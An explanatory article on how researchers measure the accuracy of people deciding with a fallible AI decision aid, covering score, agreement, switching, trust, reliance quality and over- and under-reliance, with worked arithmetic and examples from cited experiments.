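# Measuring Task Performance When People Decide With a Fallible AI Aid

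## Counting correct decisions made with a fallible aid

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use decision aids to read scans, banks to judge loan applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The recommendation may come from a simple statistical formula or a large language model, and both are sometimes wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and medicine have run many experiments on how well people decide with a fallible aid. They most often report the number of correct decisions.

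That count, the score, is the number of cases on which the participant's final decision matches the answer key, which is the list of answers that the researchers treat as correct. Dividing it by the number of decisions gives a share:

score = correct final decisions ÷ all final decisions

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) give this formula and call the score "accuracy", the usual term in the literature. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 16 used this score, more than used any other measure. Applying the same formula to the aid's own recommendations gives the aid's accuracy.

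### A typical experiment

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from a public collection of American census records and listed eight facts, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The recorded incomes served as the correct answers. The aid was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The researchers fitted it to 70% of the records and picked 20 cases from the remaining 30% for the main task. The model was right on 15 of them.

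Each participant took a tutorial, answered qualification questions and worked through two practice cases that came with the correct answers. For each of the 20 main cases, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence on a slider, saw the aid's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Only the final decision counted toward the score. The researchers promised a one-dollar bonus for a score above 90%, or at least 19 of the 20 cases correct. The aid was right on 15 cases, so participants could not earn the bonus by always following it.

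Researchers usually run such an experiment in several versions and compare the average scores. In this experiment, 50 participants saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation and 44 did not, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

The researchers also decide how often the aid is wrong. Ma and colleagues did so by choosing the cases. Others script the advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency care for injured patients, clinicians used a simulated aid that was right 75% of the time, a rate the researchers took from earlier studies. The researchers told the clinicians that the aid could make mistakes, but not how often.

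In a simple example, a participant decides 20 cases, each with two possible answers. The aid is right on 16 of them, and her final decisions are correct on 15. Her score is 75%, and the aid's accuracy is 80%.

### Answering first, or seeing the advice at once

The income experiment used an answer-first design ("sequential" in the literature), in which participants answer alone, then see the advice and may revise their answer. In an advice-at-once design ("concurrent"), participants see the case and the advice together and answer once.

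Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used the advice-at-once design in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They showed 240 people 16 used-car listings each, with photographs, technical details and the asking price, and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers. The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them. The recommendation was on screen from the start, and participants had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds before moving on. Participants who saw only the recommendation scored 61.8% on average. Those who also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone, with a written explanation for each verdict, scored 66.9%.

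Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used the answer-first design and four used advice-at-once, and some used both. These counts probably overstate how common the answer-first design is in the field, because the review included only studies that measured whether people followed correct advice and overrode incorrect advice. Several of those measures require people to answer before seeing the advice.

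When people record an answer before seeing the advice, researchers can observe directly what the advice changed. Otherwise, researchers have to infer it from a separate group that decides the same cases unaided, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to do this. Suppose 40% of the unaided group give a different answer from the aid on a case, but only 10% of the advised group do. The advice has then moved 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate for that case is 75%. Researchers can't tell from this group-level rate which individuals changed their minds.

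Schoeffer and colleagues object to the answer-first design because many real decisions include no unaided first answer, and because people may cling to an answer once they have given it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that answering first makes people follow wrong advice less often, and that people dislike it. In the paper's own experiment, 628 participants made decisions about physical exercises. Those who answered first scored about as well as those who saw similar advice from the start, but felt less competent and less autonomous. A score from one design may therefore not reliably predict the score that the same aid would produce under the other.

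### Score, agreement, switching and trust

Reports of these experiments often include three other measures alongside the score, and readers easily confuse them. The table shows all of them for the participant with 15 correct decisions, assuming that her first answer differed from the aid's in eight cases and that she switched to the aid's answer in five of those.

| Measure | What it records | In the example |
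|---|---|---|
| Score | Final decisions that match the answer key | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the aid's advice | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Switching | First answers that she gave up for the aid's answer | 5 of 8 disagreements (62.5%) |
| Trust | Her opinion of the aid, on a questionnaire | 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, say |

Agreement with the aid can be measured without an answer key, but it only loosely determines the score. If the aid is wrong on four of the 20 cases, a participant who follows it on 19 and overrides it once when it is right scores 15. A participant who follows it on only 11 also scores 15 if they override it on all four cases where it is wrong and on five where it is right.

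When people follow an aid more often, their score rises only if enough of the additional advice they follow is right. In the used-car experiment, agreement rose from about 65% with the plainest display to 74% with the fullest, and the score rose too. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people each decided 20 two-option cases with recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants who also read a neutrally worded explanation followed the recommendations significantly more often than those who saw only the recommendation, but average scores did not differ significantly between the versions. Much of the increase in agreement came from cases where the model was wrong.

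In medicine, clinicians' agreement with an AI can be mistaken for accuracy when there is no independent answer key. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers a set of 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The clinicians could see the AI's output when they chose, so the percentage measures how often they agreed with it and does not show how often either was right.

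Switching can be measured only when participants answer before seeing the aid's answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured it together with agreement and the score. In one part of their experiment, 30 people judged 50 income profiles with a single aid that was right on 70% of them. The average score was about 71%, agreement was 86% and switching was 54%. The switching figure makes sense only as a share of the cases where participant and aid initially disagreed, since people who already agree with the aid have nothing to switch. Some authors describe switching as a share of all decisions, which would make the number much smaller. In the table above, it would be 25%.

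Switching to the aid's answer can also make a decision worse, and people sometimes switch away from an answer the aid supports. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and they switched to the AI's in 395 of those. Over all 1,300, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a net gain of 26 percentage points in accuracy. In 33 of those 46, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had agreed with, so a count of switches to the AI's answer would miss them.

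Trust is an attitude, which Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish sharply from the behaviour of following or overriding an aid. People may follow an aid they do not trust because they are short of time, or override one they generally trust because they are sure of the answer. More trust is not always better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that both very high and very low trust went with worse decisions in studies of laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on it.

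### Why researchers count decisions instead of asking for opinions

Around 2020, many evaluations of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their output, relied on questionnaires about trust and satisfaction. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether answers to such questionnaires predict how well people decide. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated aid recommended an answer for each plate and was right on 75% of them. For half of the plates, it explained the recommendation with four pictures of similar meals, and for the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

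Of the 65 participants who saw explanations, 65% said they trusted the aid more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred it that way. Their overall scores were about the same with either explanation. But when the aid was wrong about a plate, they made the correct decision 63% of the time with the similar pictures and 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, so they caught fewer of the aid's errors with the explanation they trusted more. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so these two percentages are imprecise, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

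In another version of the study, 183 other people predicted what the aid would answer instead of judging the meal themselves. Researchers often use this kind of task as a proxy for actual use because it shows whether people understand the aid. Most participants in this version trusted and preferred the similar pictures. Those who judged the meals themselves had a different favourite, so opinions from the proxy task would have misled a designer even about people's opinions in actual use.

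A recent successor, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the AI's recommendation from the effect of its explanation. Its 27 participants each received up to 16 visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern, and were paid according to the number they solved. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer. Each time, they rated their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 5.

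| Stage | Score | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants scored higher when they saw the AI's answer, but they were no more confident. The explanation made them more confident without improving their scores. Anyone who had asked participants only how confident they felt would have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer alone.

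People's ratings of an aid sometimes agree with how well they perform with it. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who read explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%, against 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, and they also gave the highest ratings for clarity and understanding. But researchers can learn whether ratings match performance only by counting correct decisions as well. Marusich and colleagues also argue that a change that makes people trust an aid more is of limited use if their decisions do not improve. Ratings remain useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether people would want to use the aid.

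### From more correct decisions to better performance

Participants can decide more cases correctly without performing the task better, although most uses of the score assume that more correct decisions mean better performance. Suppose that a new screen layout raises the participant in the example from 15 correct decisions to 16. She may have looked at the cases more carefully, but she would also reach 16 by copying the aid on all 20 without looking at them. Something close to this happened in the used-car experiment. Mishra and colleagues found that participants with the fuller display followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

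The step from premise to conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. The score reflects the participant's judgement and not only the aid's accuracy.
2. The researchers set the score against a suitable comparison, such as what the same people achieve without the aid or what the aid achieves without them.
3. The answer key is right, and a sound decision based on the information in the case would match it.
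4. All errors weigh the same, so that sending a sick patient home counts for no more than alarming a healthy one.
5. The aid errs in the study as it would in use, about as often and on the same kinds of case.
6. The study has enough participants and enough cases for a difference in scores to be more than luck.

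## How the aid's accuracy and the participant's choices produce the score

In a task with two possible answers, a participant can reach a correct decision in only two ways. She can follow the aid when it is right, or override it when it is wrong. Overriding wrong advice always works, because the only other answer is the right one. The score is therefore a sum, from which Schoeffer and colleagues build their analysis:

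score = right advice followed + wrong advice overridden

Both terms are shares of all decisions, and the aid's accuracy limits each of them. With an aid that is right on 80% of cases, a participant can earn up to 80 percentage points by following and at most 20 by overriding. A second form of the same equation makes the aid's contribution plainer:

score = aid accuracy − right advice overridden + wrong advice overridden

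A participant who always follows the aid gets the aid's accuracy as her score. Overriding right advice (a wrong override) lowers her score by one case, and overriding wrong advice (a correct override) raises it by one. She beats the aid only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones.

In the used-car experiment, participants lost more than two correct decisions by overriding the aid for each one they gained. Across all versions of the display, they overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. The aid was right on 75% of the listings, so the average score was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7, or 63.9%.

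### Five ways to score 15 out of 20

A participant who decides 15 of 20 cases correctly, with an aid that is right on 16, must have made exactly one more wrong override than correct overrides. Since the aid is wrong on only four cases, the participant could have made anywhere from zero to four correct overrides.

| Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Right advice followed | All advice followed | Score |
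|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 15 |

In an answer-first design, a participant's initial answers would divide the cases further, into eight patterns of right and wrong answers, but the final score would still be 15.

The participants in the first and last rows both scored 75%, but their scores would differ with a more or less accurate aid. Suppose each follows right advice and overrides wrong advice at the same rates as before, but the aid is right on only 60% of cases. The participant who copied almost everything would score about 56%, and the one who caught every error would score about 81%. With an aid that is right on 95% of cases, they would score about 89% and 70%, respectively.

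### The range of scores at each rate of following

How often a participant follows the aid limits the range of scores she can get but doesn't determine her exact score. Suppose the aid is right in seven of ten cases and she follows it in seven. At best, she follows all seven right recommendations, overrides the three wrong ones, and scores 100%. At worst, she overrides three right recommendations, follows the other four and the three wrong ones, and scores 40%.

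Schoeffer and colleagues work out these limits for every rate of following. If *a* is the aid's accuracy and *f* is the share of its advice that the participant follows, both written as fractions, their results reduce to two expressions, in which the vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped:

lowest possible score = |*a* + *f* − 1|

highest possible score = 1 − |*a* − *f*|

The table applies them to an aid that is right on 70% of cases. The last column gives the average score of participants without discernment, who follow right and wrong advice equally often.

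| Advice followed | Lowest score | Highest score | Average without discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| 40% | 10% | 70% | 46% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 100% | 58% |
| 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A participant can score perfectly only if she follows the aid exactly as often as it is right. If she follows it less often, she must be overriding some right advice, and if she follows it more often, she must be accepting some wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues call these two cases "under-reliance" and "over-reliance", so their terms describe how often a participant follows the aid overall, not single decisions.

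Participants who override the aid too often cannot score higher than it does. They can do so only if *f*, the share of advice they follow, is greater than 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the aid's accuracy. They must follow more than 40% of the advice from a 70% accurate aid, and more than 80% from a 90% accurate aid. A doctor who rejects a quarter of a 90% accurate aid's recommendations will therefore score below the aid, however well she chooses which ones to reject.

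Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier version of this reasoning in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a pilot study in which 121 people decided on loan applications. They calculated that with an aid that is right on two-thirds of cases, a person who follows two-thirds of the advice can score anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. For a person who follows 90% of the advice, the expressions above give limits of 56.7% and 76.7%, so the paper's limits of 43.3% and 77.7% are mistaken.

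### Raising the score through compliance

The last column of the table follows from the sum at the start. A participant without discernment who follows a share *f* of the advice follows that share of the right advice and overrides the rest of the wrong advice:

average score without discernment = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

With an aid that is right 70% of the time and a participant who follows 70% of its advice, this gives 49% + 9% = 58%. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the score rises in a straight line as following increases:

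average score without discernment = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *f*

With a 70% accurate aid, the score rises by four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in how often the participant follows it. With an 80% accurate aid, it rises by six. When the participant follows every recommendation, her score equals the aid's own accuracy. She can score higher only through discernment or luck, which can matter when there are few cases.

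A new display, an explanation or a line of encouragement can therefore raise scores just by getting people to follow the aid more often. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical explanations for an aid that is 70% accurate. Without an explanation, participants follow half of the correct advice and half of the incorrect advice, and score 50%. With the first explanation, they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and all the advice they override is correct. Both explanations raise the score to 60%, so a researcher who compared only scores would judge them equally good.

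Something like the second effect accounts for most of the improvement in the used-car experiment. The fullest display raised the average score by about five points over the plainest, and Mishra and colleagues break this gain into two parts. Participants followed right advice in 58.0% of all decisions, up from 50.8%, and overrode wrong advice in 8.9%, down from 10.9%. Overall, they followed the advice 9.2 percentage points more often. With a 75% accurate aid, that increase alone would add 4.6 points to the score of people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, which is nearly the whole gain.

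The term "appropriate reliance" can be mistaken for participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues registered it as their main measure, and in a two-option task with fixed advice they define it as the correctness of the final decision, so its average is the score. Written explanations raised this average by about 2.9 points but had no measurable effect on participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong.

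Scores can also fall because people follow the aid's advice less often. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images each into categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". For each image, the workers chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right on 85% of the images, and then kept their answer or switched to the AI's. They knew that a recruitment specialist would rate them and that a good rating could bring a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many images they had classified correctly. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

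Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of the images and scored 76.4%, while those whose switching was private switched on 30.5% and scored 79.1%. The two groups' first answers were equally accurate. To test whether the visible group had also chosen less wisely when to switch, Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random. The private group's average gain from the advice fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3. Random extra overrides of the advice would have caused the same drop in score, so an employer would have been wrong to attribute it to poorer eyesight or weaker judgement.

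### Measuring the quality of reliance

To separate how often people follow an aid from how well they choose, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure of reliance quality, Q. It locates the score within the range that the rate of following allows:

Q = (score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Q is 1 when the participant makes the best possible use of her overrides and 0 when she makes the worst. For the five ways of scoring 15 out of 20, Q is 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, in the order of the table, so the same score can come with the lowest possible Q or the highest.

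Schoeffer and colleagues apply Q to an experiment from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu and colleagues, 2021). Participants read short profiles of defendants who had been released before trial and predicted whether each one would break the terms of release by being arrested again or failing to appear in court. Each profile listed seven facts, including age, type of offence and prior arrests. The aid was a simple statistical model. In one version, colours showed which facts had pushed its prediction up or down. In another, participants could also change facts, such as the defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed. Each version had 216 participants.

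The figures below cover only defendants aged 25 or over, the age group on which Liu and colleagues trained the model. Schoeffer and colleagues estimated the model's accuracy on these cases at about 67.4% by adding the reported gap between participants and model to the participants' scores. The formulas above give the possible scores and the averages without discernment.

| | Colours only | Changeable facts |
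|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Score | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| Possible scores | 53.3% to 81.5% | 55.3% to 79.5% |
| Average without discernment | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Right advice overridden | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Q | 0.29 | 0.22 |

People who decided without the model scored 60.9% on defendants in this age group, almost the same as participants who saw its predictions. But those who saw the predictions agreed with the model's wrong answers significantly more often than those who did not. They must also have agreed with more of its right answers, or their scores would have fallen. The aid changed how people reached their decisions, but the two effects on their scores cancelled out.

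Both scores also lie slightly below the average for people with no discernment. In the version with changeable facts, participants followed wrong advice significantly more often than right advice. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because some of the model's patterns went against common sense, such as a violent offence counting in a defendant's favour. In a pilot study, people tended to disagree with the model when its reasons contradicted their intuitions.

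A Q of 0.5 means that the score is halfway between the lowest and highest possible. People without discernment usually score above or below this point, so 0.5 does not generally mean chance. If the aid is 70% accurate and people follow it 70% of the time, the halfway point is 70%, but people without discernment average 58%, which is a Q of 0.3. Jakubik and colleagues expected real scores to fall near the halfway point, which would require considerable discernment.

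When people follow the aid more often than it is right, as Liu and colleagues' participants did, Q without discernment is 1 − *a*. For a 67.4% accurate aid that is about 0.33, so values of 0.29 and 0.22 are only a little below chance.

The formula makes Q depend on the aid's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe Q as independent of it and therefore suitable for comparing studies. They compare the values of 0.29 and 0.22 with values of 0.50 to 0.53 from their own experiment, in which the aid was right on 57.1% of cases. Without discernment, Q would have been about 0.43 in their experiment and 0.33 in the other. Participants in their experiment did show more discernment, but part of the gap comes from the difference between the aids. A fairer comparison would measure how far each Q lies from its own chance value.

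Q is also not very informative for participants who rarely override the aid. Someone who follows 19 of 20 recommendations has a Q of either 0 or 1, depending on a single decision, and someone who follows all 20 has no Q, because the lowest and highest possible scores are the same. A participant can also have a Q of 1 without deciding well. The participant who caught all four of the aid's errors has a Q of 1, but she also rejected five correct recommendations and would have scored higher by copying the aid.

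### When a person and a better aid do worse together

Researchers were concerned about this arithmetic long before today's AI systems. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) argued that decision aids differ from most other information systems because they rely more on algorithms that sometimes give wrong advice. They concluded that a person using such an aid can easily do worse than she would alone, even if the aid by itself does much better than she does.

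Suppose a person who is right on 60% of two-option cases uses an aid that is right on 70%. If she follows 62.5% of the advice, and is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, she scores only 55%. She gets 43.75% of the cases right by following the advice and 11.25% by overriding it.

She scores below her own 60% because she has stopped using her own knowledge but doesn't always follow the aid. If she ignored the aid and her errors were unrelated to its errors, her answers would match its advice in 60% of the cases where it was right but only 40% of those where it was wrong, because she knows something about the cases. If she instead accepts whatever advice looks plausible without working out her own answers, she may follow right and wrong advice equally often, 62.5% of the time, and lose the benefit of her knowledge.

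Most people probably follow advice less blindly than this. If the same person followed 75% of the right advice and overrode 45% of the wrong advice, she would score 66%. That is better than she would do alone but worse than the aid, so she would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

To score higher than a good aid would alone, a participant must be much more likely to override its wrong recommendations than its right ones, because most of its recommendations are right. A 70% accurate aid gives seven right recommendations for every three wrong ones, so the participant must be more than 7/3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. This ratio must exceed four with an 80% accurate aid and nine with a 90% accurate aid. Participants in the used-car experiment needed a ratio above three. They overrode about 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the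 right ones, a ratio of 1.4, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough for their overrides to improve the score.

Another objection is that a person and an aid make different mistakes and so can correct each other. If their errors are independent in the example, both are wrong on 12% of cases (40% of 30%), and at least one is right on the other 88%. The person can score 88% by choosing between her own answer and the aid's, but only if she chooses correctly every time they disagree. They disagree on 46% of all cases, made up of 28% where the aid is right and 18% where she is. To do better than always siding with the aid, she needs to settle more than 61% of the disagreements correctly.

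People and AI may not make independent errors, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for AI too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put the same questions to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions tested knowledge, reading of long texts and the ability to spot deception, among other things. The model was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority answer of the people was right on 49.9%. If the errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right and the model wrong on about 15% of the questions, but the actual share was 8.9%.

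Answering before seeing the advice gives some protection against the worst outcome. A person who does this, and keeps her answer whenever the aid agrees with it, is right on at least the 42% of cases where both are right. With independent errors, the person in the example would score 65% even if she settled every disagreement by tossing a coin. Almog's workers answered first, and all of them scored higher after seeing the advice than before. A drop to 55% is more likely when people see the advice immediately and never work out their own answer.

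### Tasks with more than two answers

When a case has three or more possible answers, a participant can override wrong advice and still be wrong. A doctor may rightly reject the aid's diagnosis of pneumonia and then choose another disease that the patient does not have. The sum changes accordingly:

score = right advice followed + wrong advice overridden with the right answer

When a task has more than two options, participants can reach a given score in more ways. If the aid is right on 16 of 20 cases, a participant can score 15 in 15 ways, compared with five when there are two options, because she may also have rejected wrong recommendations without finding the right answer. The lowest possible score also falls. Someone who overrides a 70% accurate aid on every case scores exactly 30% with two options, but may score zero with four.

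Compliance affects the score even more in tasks with more than two possible answers. Suppose that each case has four possible answers, and that participants without discernment replace the advice they reject with a random choice among the other three. If the aid is 70% accurate, following it ten percentage points more often adds six points to the score, compared with four in a two-option task. Real participants usually do better than a random choice, but the less they know about the right answer, the more an intervention can raise their score just by making them follow the aid more often.

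Schoeffer and colleagues analyze only tasks with two options, and note that their analysis would need changes for tasks with more options or for numerical decisions, such as the size of a loan. Researchers can simplify the choice by restricting what participants may do after seeing the advice. Each of Almog's images belonged to one of 16 categories, but after seeing the AI's recommendation, workers could only keep their own answer or take the AI's. Overriding wrong advice therefore gave a correct result only if the worker's first answer was right. Across all images, about 55% of first answers were right.

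Xu and colleagues, by contrast, let participants answer as they wished. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The average score rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. With help, people scored 17.4 percentage points higher when the model's answer was right and 5.3 points higher when it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones.

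## Scoring separately the cases where the advice was right and where it was wrong

A participant's score mixes the ability to accept right advice with the ability to reject wrong advice. Researchers can separate the two by scoring the cases where the aid was right separately from those where it was wrong. The table shows these separate scores for two of the people who scored 15 out of 20 in the earlier example, the one who followed all but one recommendation and the one who caught all four of the aid's errors.

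| | Followed almost everything | Caught every error |
|---|---|---|
| Score where the advice was right | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Score where the advice was wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Total score | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

These two people need different help. One needs practice in spotting the aid's errors, and the other needs better reasons to accept its advice.

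Most studies report errors instead of correct decisions. In their income experiment, Ma and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that led to a wrong final decision, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that led to a wrong final decision. Under these definitions, the participant who followed almost everything has an over-reliance of 100% and an under-reliance of 6%, while the one who caught every error has 0% and 31%. Other researchers judge over-reliance by the payoff a person could have expected when she decided.

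In the income experiment, average scores did not differ significantly between people who saw the aid's confidence and people who did not. Scoring the two cases separately shows that those who saw it followed less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, which have opposite effects on the score. In a later experiment, Ma and colleagues helped people judge how sure they should be of their own answers. Scores rose because people accepted more of the right advice, though they did not follow less of the wrong advice.

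### A split score without first answers

Researchers can split the score by whether the advice was right in either design, because the calculation requires only the advice, the final decision and the answer key. Xu and colleagues did this when they compared people who saw the model's two most likely answers with a separate unaided group.

| | Unaided | With suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
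| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

Only the first gain is statistically significant, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of over-reliance. They also report that when the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. In these cases, people were right 22.0% of the time when they adopted a suggestion, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, and 28.9% of the time when they did not.

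The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than it looks. Accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong, as it would have if the suggestions had misled more people than they helped. It is also uncertain whether the suggestions helped more on the questions the model got right. The gains on the two sets of questions differ by 12.1 points, but the standard error of that difference, estimated from the published confidence intervals, is about 7 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

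In another form of help the experiment tested, the model broke each question into parts and passed the parts where its confidence was lowest to people. Accuracy was 35.8% where the model was right and 20.5% where it was wrong, and neither figure differs significantly from unaided accuracy. Xu and colleagues link the absence of a lopsided gain to a lower risk of over-reliance, but help that improves nothing would also produce no such gain.

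### Adding the first answer

A split score doesn't show whether a person followed the aid or would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers need to know what each person answered before seeing the advice to tell these cases apart. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns.

The table gives these counts for two people. Ana, the participant from the opening example, disagreed with the aid in eight cases and switched to its answer in five. Ben ended with the same results but never changed an answer.

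| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 10 | 14 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both score 14 of 16 where the advice was right and 1 of 4 where it was wrong. But Ana's first answers were right on only 12 of the 20 cases, so she gained three correct decisions after seeing the advice. Ben's first answers were already right on 15, so he gained none.

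In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that capture this difference. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) restate and apply them in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

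A third measure, accuracy after initial disagreement, is the share of all initial disagreements that end in a correct decision.

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reliance on the aid | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

With two possible answers, accuracy after initial disagreement is an average of the two ratios, weighted by the number of cases each ratio covers. It therefore depends on whether the person or the aid is usually right when they disagree. The aid was right in six of Ana's eight disagreements, so she would have reached 75% accuracy in those cases by switching to its answer every time.

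Neither ratio measures skill by itself. A person who never switches scores 100% on relative self-reliance and 0% on relative reliance on the aid, and a person who always switches scores the reverse. If someone switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two ratios add up to 100%. In a two-option task, the amount by which the sum exceeds 100% measures discernment, and Ana's sum is 117%.

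Von Felten and colleagues' experiment shows what can go wrong when a reader looks at only one ratio. Forty-six people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI models in turn. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so that it recommended dengue too often.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
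|---|---|---|
| Relative reliance on the aid | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

People ignored most of the biased model's advice, including advice that would have corrected their mistakes, so they appear to have done better with that model if judged by relative self-reliance alone. Von Felten and colleagues treat 33% as the chance level for both ratios because there were three diseases. But someone who decided whether to switch by tossing a coin at every disagreement would get about 50% on both, so many people above 33% may have been unable to tell right advice from wrong.

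### Names and current practice

Different authors give the same pattern different names. Raees and Papangelis compare three naming schemes for the eight patterns. The pattern in which a person starts out wrong and switches to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

The schemes also produce different numbers. By Ma and colleagues' definition, Ana over-relied on three of four wrong recommendations. In two of those three, she had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, so by their definition she over-relied on one of two. Over-reliance rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same definition.

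Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. After the total score, the most common measure was over-reliance, which 13 studies reported. Ten reported relative reliance on the aid, nine reported relative self-reliance, eight reported under-reliance, and five reported accuracy after initial disagreement. Like the counts of study designs, these figures may not hold for the whole field because of how the review selected its studies.

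Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers pay less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance. This is a problem because a designer can reduce over-reliance simply by discouraging people from using the aid, and people who override every recommendation never over-rely on it.

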